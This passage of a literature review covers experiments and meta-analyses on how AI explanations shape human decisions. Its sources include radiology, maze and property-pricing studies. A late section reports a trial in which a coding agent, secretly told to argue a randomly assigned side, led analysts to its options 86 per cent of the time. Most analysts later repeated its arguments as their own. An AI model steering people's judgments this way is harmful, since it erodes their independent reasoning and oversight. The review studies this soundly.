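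One result from the loan experiment fits sensemaking theory well. Confidence fell mainly among participants who said the AI's approach was unlike their own, and hardly changed among those who saw their own reasoning in the charts. The first group seem to have questioned their frame because something clashed with it. But the researchers grouped participants by what they said after seeing the explanations, and compared each group with everyone who had seen no explanations. Those who reported a mismatch may have been readier to doubt themselves from the start.

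The two papers' findings are compatible, because Hunsicker and colleagues showed people explanations of individual scores, while the estate agents studied the AI's general logic before they saw any of the cases they had to decide. An explanation attached to an output may work as an argument for that output. When people see a general explanation first, they have no output to accept or reject yet, so they can compare the AI's reasoning with their own. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of explanation directly, and the tasks, participants and measures also differed.

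### What people learn from explanations

An explanation might also improve later decisions by teaching people about the task. Förster, Broder and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more, tell me more*, asked 573 people to match street photographs to Berlin, Hamburg, Tel Aviv or Jerusalem. After each answer, everyone saw which city the AI had chosen. One group also saw the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the AI's choice, such as the red brick typical of Hamburg. The AI was right about 88 per cent of the time on test photographs. Participants were not told which answers were correct while they worked.

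Participants saw each explanation after they had answered, so it could only help them with later photographs. The experiment, a series of ten photographs, was therefore a small version of the loop in sensemaking theory. The mediator was informativeness, which participants rated by judging how relevant, useful and accurate the feedback was.

In the whole sample, explanations had no significant direct effect on the number of correct answers. Förster and colleagues then split participants by whether they had ever visited Germany or Israel. Among the 233 who had not, explanations raised informativeness by 0.29, and higher informativeness was associated with better performance (0.24). The indirect effect was 0.07, or about an eighth of one more photograph answered correctly out of ten, and was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Among the 340 who had visited, explanations did not affect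 informativeness but had a direct effect on performance of 0.18, also significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Förster and colleagues conclude that explanations help novices by informing them and help more knowledgeable people in some other way. They infer this because a link was significant in one group but not in the other, which is weaker evidence than testing the difference between the groups. A past visit is also a rough measure of knowledge, and since 249 of the participants came from Germany, the split may largely separate people who live there from people who don't.

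Participants also rated the feedback after completing all ten photographs. Those who were good at the task would have seen the AI agree with them most of the time, and might have rated its feedback as more informative for that reason. In that case, better performance would have raised the informativeness ratings, not the other way round.

The experiment gives another reason to be wary of self-ratings. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned correlated strongly with how informative they found the feedback (0.66) but hardly at all with how many photographs they got right (0.06). If the researchers had measured success by self-rated learning, the explanations would have looked quite effective for people new to the two countries.

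In the earlier paper *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) measured what people believed about the task before and after seeing explanations. They asked 153 property experts how much a balcony, the city and the local share of Green voters raised or lowered the price of a flat. The experts then priced eight flats with no help, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation, and afterwards answered the original questions again.

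Their beliefs changed by an average of €166 per square metre with no help, €165 with predictions alone, and €299 with explanations. Bauer and colleagues modelled the new belief as a mixture of the old one and the figure in the explanation:

$$\text{new belief} = w \times \text{old belief} + (1 - w) \times \text{explanation}$$

Seeing explanations moved about 0.25 of the weight from the old belief to the explanation. If an expert thought a balcony added €500 and the AI's figure was €100, she would end up about €100 closer to the AI's figure than if she had seen no explanation.

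However, the experts learned unevenly from explanations, giving more weight to those that agreed with their existing beliefs about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. For beliefs they held with confidence, the weight was 0.446 when the explanation agreed and 0.145 when it disagreed. This is confirmation bias. In terms of data-frame theory, the experts were mostly elaborating their frames when they could have been questioning them.

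The changed beliefs also affected decisions about a different market. The explanations all concerned Frankfurt and Cologne, but the last flat was in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany. When it was in a district with few Green voters, experts who had seen explanations valued it at €3,140 per square metre on average, compared with €5,141 for experts who had seen only predictions. The first group had applied a pattern from two rich western cities to a place where it may not hold, although their estimates were not significantly less accurate.

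In the paper's other experiment, with 607 laypeople, explanations did make decisions worse. Participants decided whether to invest with borrowers based on ten personal traits. They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's predictions, and finally judged the first ten borrowers again without the AI. When the AI's predictions were available, participants who also saw explanations chose correctly 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent for those who saw only predictions. The explanations presented competitiveness as a bad sign, which many participants already believed, and participants who saw them began to give that trait too much weight. For the most competitive borrowers, they overruled 46.5 per cent of the AI's predictions of repayment, compared with 21.2 per cent in the other group.

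The gap remained after the AI was removed. Participants who had seen explanations made 56.5 per cent of their decisions correctly, against 62.7 per cent for those who had not. Bauer and colleagues ran no formal mediation test, but this last stage provides some of the same evidence. No explanation was on the screen to catch people's attention or make the advice look impressive, so their lower accuracy came from something they had retained from the earlier stage. The most plausible cause is a changed belief about competitive people. This is some of the better evidence here that an explanation can affect decisions by changing how people understand a task, although in this case it made the decisions worse.

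The measurement is still incomplete. In the investment experiment, the researchers inferred people's beliefs from their choices, so they had no separate measure of the mediator. In the property experiment, they measured beliefs separately but found no significant effect on accuracy in Chemnitz. Both experiments concern what Holstein and Satzger call the domain mental model, and neither paper's main result depends on whether people understood the AI.

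### Tests of actual understanding

Testing the usual mediation claim requires an experiment that measures how well people understand the AI and then scores their decisions. Several studies do part of this. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* used an objective, preregistered prediction test, but did not ask people to make their own decisions with the AI's help.

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) measured both how well people understood an AI agent and how well they performed with it. Participants played a surveillance game alongside the agent after reading a document about it, practising with it, or doing neither. A quiz then tested whether they knew how the agent behaved, for instance whether it would make a detour to identify nearby targets on its way to another area. The researchers predicted that preparation would improve both quiz and game scores, but stated these as separate hypotheses.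 To test mediation, they would also need to check whether any gain in quiz scores accounted for the gain in game scores.

The experiment with estate agents provides more direct evidence. It tested objectively whether they understood the AI by having them guess what price it would predict for each flat. Agents who had studied the charts were no better at this than the others, so the first link was close to zero. Yet those who had studied the charts divided the work with the AI much better and cut the average error by almost half. Their trust also rose by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. This accounted for 31 per cent of the increase in how often they used the AI, but it did not explain why they chose the right flats to hand over.

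In this experiment, an explanation improved decisions without detectably improving people's ability to predict the AI. Guessing exact prices for four flats is a difficult and noisy test, and it may have missed something the agents learned about the AI. But a researcher who expected the explanation to improve decisions by improving understanding of the AI would have to count this as a failure of the first link, from explanation to understanding.

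The table sets out what each experiment measured and what it found for each of the two links.

| Study | Design feature | Mediator measured | First link | Second link | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matschak and colleagues | Explanation of each output | Perceived transparency, then trust and responsibility | Small increase in transparency (0.192) | Total of 0.173, with opposing parts | Harmful switches |
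| Hunsicker and colleagues | Explanation of each output; the mediation test used output accuracy instead | Violated expectations, one question | Explanations had no detectable effect; wrong outputs raised it by 0.62 points | Carried the accuracy effect on trust fully and on following the AI partly | Trust; distance from the AI's score |
| Förster and colleagues | Highlighted areas in feedback | Self-rated informativeness | 0.29 for people new to both countries; none detected for the rest | 0.24 and 0.14 | Correct answers |
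| *Knowing (Not) to Know* | Charts of the AI's general logic | Match between confidence and own accuracy | Overconfidence fell by 14 points (agents) and 8 (finance workers) | Carried 23% and 104% of the effect on use of the AI | Use of the AI; prediction errors |
| Bauer and colleagues | Explanation of each output | Beliefs about the task, before and after | Beliefs moved towards explanations, more so when the two agreed | No formal test; accuracy stayed lower after explanations ended (laypeople) | Correct investments; flat prices |
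| *Can AI Help Explain AI?* | Text from a language model beside charts | Perceived understanding | Increase | Went with higher trust | Perceived trust |

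## Experiments and meta-analyses of how explanations affect decisions

Mediation analysis divides up the total effect of a design on decisions, so it helps to know how large that effect is. The total effect of explanations is small, at least in the usual kind of experiment, where people make a series of choices with an AI's advice.

### The size of the effect

In the meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles on tasks in which each decision is either right or wrong. Haag measured each effect as the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much accuracy varies from person to person.

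| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI without them | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| The same, studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, explanations that show which inputs mattered | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
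| The same, explanations by similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, explanations of what would change the output | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an AI with explanations makes people about 5 points more accurate than they are alone, and adding explanations to an AI's advice makes them about 1 point more accurate. Most of the benefit comes from the AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found the same pattern in one experiment, where the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37 per cent to about 50 per cent and explanations added nothing.

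Even the 1-point gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated the studies' risk of bias on criteria such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they reported results selectively. The four studies with a high risk showed the largest benefit from explanations. Without them, the pooled effect falls to 0.07, and its interval just includes zero.

An experiment needs about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.09. The experiments that measured mediators had far fewer participants, so finding no total effect in any one of them is only weak evidence that there is none.

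Haag also found no significant difference between types of explanation. The intervals for examples and for explanations of what would change the output are wide, so a modest difference could still exist, but type alone does not seem to account for the mixed results. Haag suggests that the fit between explanation and task matters more. According to cognitive fit theory, information in a form that suits the task helps people build a useful mental picture of the problem, which improves their performance. This is a mediation claim, but the meta-analysis could not test it because it had no measure of fit or of people's mental pictures.

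*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier meta-analysis, covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. This finding about explanations is weaker evidence than Haag's because it comes from comparing experiments with different tasks and AI systems, whereas Haag compared groups within the same experiment.

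Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. With its help, people's accuracy rose from 81 to 90 per cent at classifying birds and from 55 to 69 per cent at spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI alone was still more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, what Holstein and Satzger call the domain mental model may matter more than knowing how the AI reasons.

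The latest pooled estimate covers only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find, screen and read papers, and by late October 2026 had 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

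That result is exploratory, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of features they tested. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways, such as having a more accurate AI. And if an AI is better than its users, an explanation that only persuades them to follow the AI will increase their gain over working alone.

### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

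Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had already noticed this problem in the early evidence for explanations. In the studies they reviewed, people with an AI's help were more accurate than people alone, but less accurate than the AI alone.

To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the participants. The 1,626 crowd workers either decided whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the questions. Some participants saw its answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions.

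On the beer reviews, people alone were 82 per cent accurate. They reached 89 per cent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and test questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so a gain of 1 percentage point on those would cancel out a loss of about 5 points on the other eight.

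Explanations written by a person did not help significantly either, so the poor quality of machine explanations can't be the only reason for the lack of benefit. Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations that argued for two answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy hardly changed. In terms of data-frame theory, they may have questioned one frame without finding a better one.

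For the book reviews, by contrast, explaining the AI's answer improved participants' accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, compared with showing only its confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI make such obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on it less.

### Radiologists with an AI that beat most of them

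Positive and negative effects can average out to near zero even when the AI gives no explanations. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray either alone or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimate of how likely various conditions were, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

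The researchers scored how well the AI and each radiologist separated patients with a condition from those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78 per cent of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of the two would have scored 0.88. Yet access to the AI did not make radiologists more accurate on average, even though it narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18 per cent. It improved their accuracy when the AI predicted with confidence that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI's prediction was uncertain. Access to clinical history, by contrast, narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the specialists' opinion by 4 per cent.

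Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the two sources of information as follows:

$$\log(\text{odds after seeing the AI}) = b \times (\text{AI's evidence}) + d \times \log(\text{her own odds})$$

An ideal reasoner gives full weight to her own evidence and the AI's ($b = d = 1$), but counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to her. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

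Suppose a radiologist starts with a 25 per cent chance that a patient has cancer, which is odds of 1 to 3. She notices an irregular edge that triples the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. The software has detected only the same edge, so it also reports 50 per cent. Its report adds no new information, so she should stay at 50 per cent. If she treats it as independent evidence, she triples the odds again and reaches 75 per cent. If she also gives it only half the weight of independent evidence ($b = 0.5$), she multiplies the odds by $\sqrt{3}$ and reaches 63 per cent. The two errors partly offset each other, but she is still too confident.

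Agarwal and colleagues asked radiologists for probabilities as well as decisions, and many of the radiologists assessed the same patient with and without the AI. These data give a closer view of the radiologists' thinking than accuracy alone, but they don't show whether the radiologists combined the evidence badly or combined it well but had a wrong mental model of the AI. Agarwal and colleagues leave that question open. If the mental model is at fault, an explanation could help by showing that the AI relied on an edge the radiologist had already considered, but the experiment did not test this.

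Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggests another remedy in an interview by Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*. Developers could train an AI to focus on information its users lack. Moehring also describes an experiment in which fact-checkers, like the radiologists, gave the AI too little weight. The fact-checkers did so mostly because they overrated their own information, whereas the radiologists mostly underrated the AI. A design that reduces overconfidence, as the charts did for the estate agents, might therefore help the fact-checkers more than the radiologists.

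### What a total effect can say about mediation

Average accuracy can stay the same because explanations have no effect or because effects through understanding and trust cancel out. A small improvement is just as ambiguous. If a task has two possible answers, an explanation changes accuracy by

$$p\,\Delta_R - (1 - p)\,\Delta_W$$

Here $p$ is the share of cases the AI gets right, $\Delta_R$ is the change in how often people accept its right answers, and $\Delta_W$ is the change in how often they accept its wrong ones. The table applies this to an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. All changes are in percentage points.

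| What the explanation does | Acceptance of right answers | Acceptance of wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes people agree more with everything | +5 | +5 | +3 |
| Helps people catch mistakes | 0 | −15 | +3 |
| Makes people agree more, especially with mistakes | +2 | +8 | 0 |
| Has no effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two explanations improve accuracy equally, but only the second helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The small average benefit Haag found could come from either.

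Two experiments from 2026 reported results separately for right and wrong AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined answer and by 3.8 points when it split its advice by type of input. There was no evidence that explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently, so the result resembles the first row. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and accuracy hardly changed. This result is closer to the third row.

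Splitting the results this way narrows down what happened but does not identify the mediator. People may accept more wrong answers because they trust the AI more, because they feel less responsible for the outcome, or because they thought carefully about the explanation and found it convincing. The last case is sensemaking that led to a wrong conclusion, so a rise in overreliance does not show that people failed to engage with the explanation.

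If two strong chains usually cancelled out, they would probably do so to different degrees in different tasks, and results would vary widely between studies. Haag found moderate variation among 68 comparisons of AI with and without explanations. After Haag removed the five most unusual results, chance could account for most of the remaining variation. This suggests that explanations usually have a small effect, rather than strong effects that cancel out. But removing the most unusual results necessarily reduces variation, and those five may be the cases where one chain was much stronger than the other.

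These averages also provide little evidence about learning, because Haag left out experiments in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, as preparation for the next one. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls for research on people and AI to address human learning explicitly. If sensemaking mainly helps people with later cases, Haag's estimate would exclude most of its benefit.

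### Whether explanations work by making answers easier to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, attribute the mixed results to the effort it takes to check the AI's answer. They treat overreliance as a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. In their account, people weigh the effort of accepting the AI's answer, checking it or doing the task alone against the likely benefit of each.

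For example, suppose an AI is right four times out of five and each correct answer earns 50 cents. Someone who accepts every answer earns an average of 40 cents a question. Someone who checks every answer and always finds the right one earns 50 cents, so checking adds 10 cents a question. If a correct answer earns only 1 cent, checking adds a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted route to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

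- On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route made no detectable difference to overreliance. On mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate.
- The same kind of route written out in words ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation.
- When the route turned blue after passing through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, with about three AI mistakes each.
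- People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

Fok and Weld (2023) go further in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that explanations help people and AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that a person can use them to verify the AI's answer. For example, a maze is hard to solve, but a route drawn through it is easy to check. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source can likewise confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighted praise in a film review can't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may later call the film terrible. Both explanations highlight text, but only the first lets a person check the answer, which could help explain why Haag found no difference between types of explanation.

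Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the explanations did not let people check the AI's answer, and people with AI did not beat the better of people alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanations did allow checking, and the combination beat both. In the other three, the combination beat both without checkable explanations, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The perfect fit with the theory is weaker evidence than it seems because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, and the studies' results were already public.

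Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges each choice by whether the AI turned out to be right. Suppose a person is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI 99.999 per cent. Following the AI is sensible even in the rare case where it is wrong, yet the usual definition counts that case as overreliance. They would call reliance appropriate when the person follows whichever of the two is more likely to be right. In a mediation test, an explanation could therefore improve how someone decides whether to rely on the AI without improving the score on a particular set of cases.

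The maze studies support the idea that the effort of checking affects overreliance. Written and highlighted routes contain the same information, but only highlighted routes reduced overreliance. Higher pay also reduced it, without any change to the explanation. Neither result rules out understanding as a cause, because written routes are harder to understand as well as harder to check, and people who are paid more may think harder about every part of the task.

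Other results are hard to explain by checking alone. The estate agents who studied charts of the AI's general logic made fewer errors, even though they had no answers to verify when they chose which flats to hand over to the AI. Fok and Weld could reply that their theory concerns advice people see before deciding, and that the AI alone still did better than these agents. That would defend the theory, but it would not explain why the agents improved. In the investment experiment by Bauer and colleagues, people who had seen explanations kept making worse decisions after the AI was gone, when they had no advice to check.

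Checking an answer can also be a form of sensemaking. Someone who follows the AI's route through a maze, sees it pass through a wall and rejects the suggested exit has tested an account and abandoned it, without needing to know why the AI makes such mistakes. The maze results therefore count against the idea that explanations must improve people's mental model of the AI, but they are compatible with the idea that explanations help people make sense of a particular case. Vasconcelos and colleagues mostly inferred checking from how often people accepted wrong answers, so researchers still need to measure it directly as a mediator.

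Radiologists can often use an explanation to check only part of an AI's answer. If the software reports that a spot has an irregular edge, a radiologist can see within seconds whether it does, but an irregular edge does not prove that the spot is cancer. She could confirm that the explanation is accurate and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

Fok and Weld suggest testing their theory by asking people which of three exits has the shortest route, instead of whether an exit is reachable. Showing only the route to the AI's choice should help little, because people would still have to find the other two routes, but showing the shortest routes to all three exits should help a lot. This would test whether checking matters, although people who see all three routes also have more information.

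Another experiment could separately vary how easily people can check the AI's answers and how well they understand its errors. Some people would get a highlighted route, some a lesson on the kinds of maze where the AI goes wrong, some both, and some neither. If the lesson alone reduced overreliance as much as the route did, easier checking could not be the only way such help works.

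## Experiments in which a language model supplies the reasoning

Most of the explanations in the experiments so far were charts, highlighted words or similar cases, and people had to turn them into an account of the situation themselves. A language model can write the whole account. Suppose the radiologist's software now writes that the spot has an irregular edge, that such edges are more common in cancers than in harmless spots, and that she should therefore order a CT scan. She could agree and repeat the argument in her report within a minute. The report would be just as coherent if she had copied the argument without thinking about it as if she had carefully weighed scar against tumour.

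Sensemaking is harder to measure when the AI supplies arguments, because a person's explanation may be borrowed reasoning, an account that the AI composed and the person repeats. When Le and colleagues asked people to explain their house-price estimates in writing, the answers revealed something about the participants' thinking because the AI had supplied only numbers.

The timing of the AI's account may matter too. Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, point out that people's understanding is vague for much of the sensemaking process. They cite research on group work in which seeing someone else's insight too early could lead people to focus on it without checking its quality. They expect AI to have the same effect, because it usually offers a clear interpretation while the user's own is still forming. For example, an AI that helps detectives might link a few clues into a convincing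 story despite missing evidence. Their short paper has no data, but a trial later in 2026 provided some.

### The analysts' trial

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts still make the decisions that matter when they hand work to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by writing and running code. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026) with 50 analysts who estimate cause and effect from data. The analysts worked with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, which also employs two of the three researchers.

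The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or discontinue an advisory service for its members. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent, but had not said how to measure productivity. The analysts had to settle this and three other questions of method, each with two defensible answers, before making a recommendation.

These choices could decide the outcome. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5 per cent and operating costs by 4 per cent. It passes the board's test if the measure is yield per hectare, but fails if the measure is yield per dollar spent, which rises by only about 1 per cent.

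A coin flip set which option the agent would favour on each of the four questions and on the recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. It was not allowed to invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence was clearly against that option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

Participants in the trial chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, gives the figure for each question.

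| Question | The two options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | All equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By how they changed after joining, or by their levels of productivity after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Those enrolled in the service, or the whole membership | 81% |

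On average, about 86 per cent of analysts chose an option when the coin flip led the agent to favour it, and about 14 per cent did when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points (95 per cent interval 60 to 83).

Analysts stated a preference before the agent gave its own in only 38 cases. In those cases, they switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent argued for a different choice on two of the questions, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in a single line.

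The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the service, 54 per cent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured discontinuing the service. Herdagdelen and colleagues report an effect of 17 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.069). They suggest that once an analyst had an estimate, the board's threshold mostly determined the recommendation.

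But the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four method questions correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore reject the agent's final advice and still reach a conclusion that depended on its earlier advice.

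The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report. This weakens the protection against choosing an analysis to suit the data. It hardly affects the main result, because the coin flips made the comparison fair and a 72-point difference is too large to depend on fine details of the analysis. The late registration is more of a reason for caution about the smaller effects.

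The trial also used an agent instructed to take sides, which may have argued harder than an ordinary one would. But ordinary agents have preferences too. Without an assigned side, the agent made the same five choices in 91 per cent of test runs. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and they worked on a single task with artificial data.

### Whose reasoning the analysts reported

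After the task, the analysts answered questions about why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to see their conversation with the agent. Most remembered their choices accurately, but 77 per cent repeated arguments that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

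The 15 per cent figure probably understates how many analysts knew where their arguments came from. Someone who is asked why she weighted all farms equally will naturally give a reason, even if she remembers that a colleague suggested the weighting. The question about ownership is more direct, and nearly half of the analysts did not rate the recommendation as more their own. Confidence ratings could not be used to identify the analysts who had followed the agent on all four questions, since they averaged 71 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the others averaged 73.

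In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) takes this result to suggest that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully capture its influence. The problem is worse for a test of mediation, because analysts may come up with their reasons only after deciding.

Suppose that every analyst accepts the agent's choices to save time, except for a few who reject them on a whim. Afterwards, each analyst writes down an argument for whichever option he or she chose. A researcher uses these written reasons as the mediator:

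1. The coin flip changes the share of analysts who choose an option by 72 percentage points.
2. It changes the share who give reasons for that option by the same 72 points, because everyone's reasons match their choice.
3. Among analysts who gave the same reasons, the coin flip makes no further difference to the choice, so the direct effect is zero.
4. The whole effect of 72 points appears to pass through the analysts' reasons, although in this example nobody thought of a reason until after deciding.

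Herdagdelen and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing the written answers with the arguments the agent had already made in the recorded conversation. The comparison shows which of the agent's arguments reappeared in the answers, but not whether an analyst had thought of the same argument independently or had checked it before accepting it.

### Persuasion or going along

A charitable explanation for the analysts' behaviour is that the agent persuaded them with good arguments. Someone who hears a good reason to measure yield per hectare, considers it and adopts it has made sense of the problem with help, which is normal on the social view of sensemaking. If so, the analysts' later accounts would be accurate, because they had adopted the agent's reasons as their own.

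The 86 per cent figure is consistent with this explanation. Both options were defensible, and many analysts probably had no strong view when the agent spoke. If two methods seem about equally good, even a modest argument for one is a sensible reason to choose it. The 60 per cent who switched are harder to explain this way because they gave up an existing preference, but they too may have heard an argument they had not considered.

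The coin flips do show that the options' quality did not determine which one convinced the analysts. An analyst persuaded to weight farms equally would probably have chosen to weight them by production if the coin had landed the other way. Good sensemaking should partly protect against this, because testing an account means looking for the case against it. KIberblick reports that on 39 per cent of the decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. On 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a side. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently.

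A larger study of persuasion suggests one reason such arguments work. In four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, even when the human experts chose their topics and prepared in advance. Much of the advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI restricted to human writing speed and message length.

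This finding fits either explanation of the analysts' behaviour. More information is often a good reason to change one's mind, but it also takes longer to check, and an analyst with an hour to finish may give up checking and accept the conclusion. The experiments were also about opinions and donations to charity, and people may think differently about these than about statistical methods.

The analysts' trial can't distinguish between the two explanations, and Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along". Another trial could have some agents state a preference without reasons, some give good reasons and some give irrelevant ones. If analysts followed all three about equally often, the arguments would have little effect. If only good reasons changed their choices, the case for persuasion would be much stronger. The researchers could also ask analysts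 to make the best case for the option they had rejected, which would be difficult for someone who had only repeated the agent's argument.

According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, the researchers recommend agents that present the strongest arguments for both sides, or that ask for the user's view first. The first suggestion resembles evaluative AI. In the trial, analysts who had already stated a different preference still switched in 60 per cent of cases, below the overall rate of 86 per cent, so forming a view first may help. But these analysts may simply have been more sure of themselves than the rest.

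### Decisions without a right answer

Accuracy can't measure the quality of the analysts' four choices because none of them had a right answer. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that overreliance and appropriate reliance can't be measured without a right answer either. An analyst could have made four reasonable choices by following the agent's advice every time or by rejecting it every time.

Disagreement of this kind is common without AI. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) note that independent teams testing the same hypothesis on the same data regularly reach conflicting conclusions. They found that AI analysts produce a similar variety of analyses when the model and the wording of the instructions vary. It would be unfair to call the agent's influence harmful just because its preferences were arbitrary, since the analyst's own preference might have come from whichever method she learned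 first.

Human analysts learned different methods from different teachers, but many of them may now use the same model. Suppose 20 teams analyse the farming data with agents that all favour yield per hectare. If teams follow their agents as often as the analysts followed theirs on the four questions, about 17 will choose that measure. A reader might take their agreement as strong evidence that the measure is right, although all the teams received the same advice. IT之家 reports that the researchers are concerned about this kind of false consensus.

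Researchers can still judge how well someone made a decision, and the following checks do not need a right answer:

- *Whether the conclusion follows from the analysis.* Herdagdelen and colleagues tested whether the agent could lead analysts to make a recommendation that did not fit their own estimate, such as expanding a service that had fallen short of the board's target. They estimated an effect of 23 percentage points, but the result was inconclusive (p = 0.110).
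- *Whether the person considered the alternatives.* The conversation record shows whether an analyst asked about the other option. Asking is only a rough sign of careful thought, since she might ignore the reply.
- *Whether the conclusion survives other reasonable choices.* Four questions with two options each give 16 possible analyses. If 15 of them favour expanding the service, the recommendation is much safer than if eight do. Turner recommends that analysts be able to explain how their conclusions might change under the alternatives.

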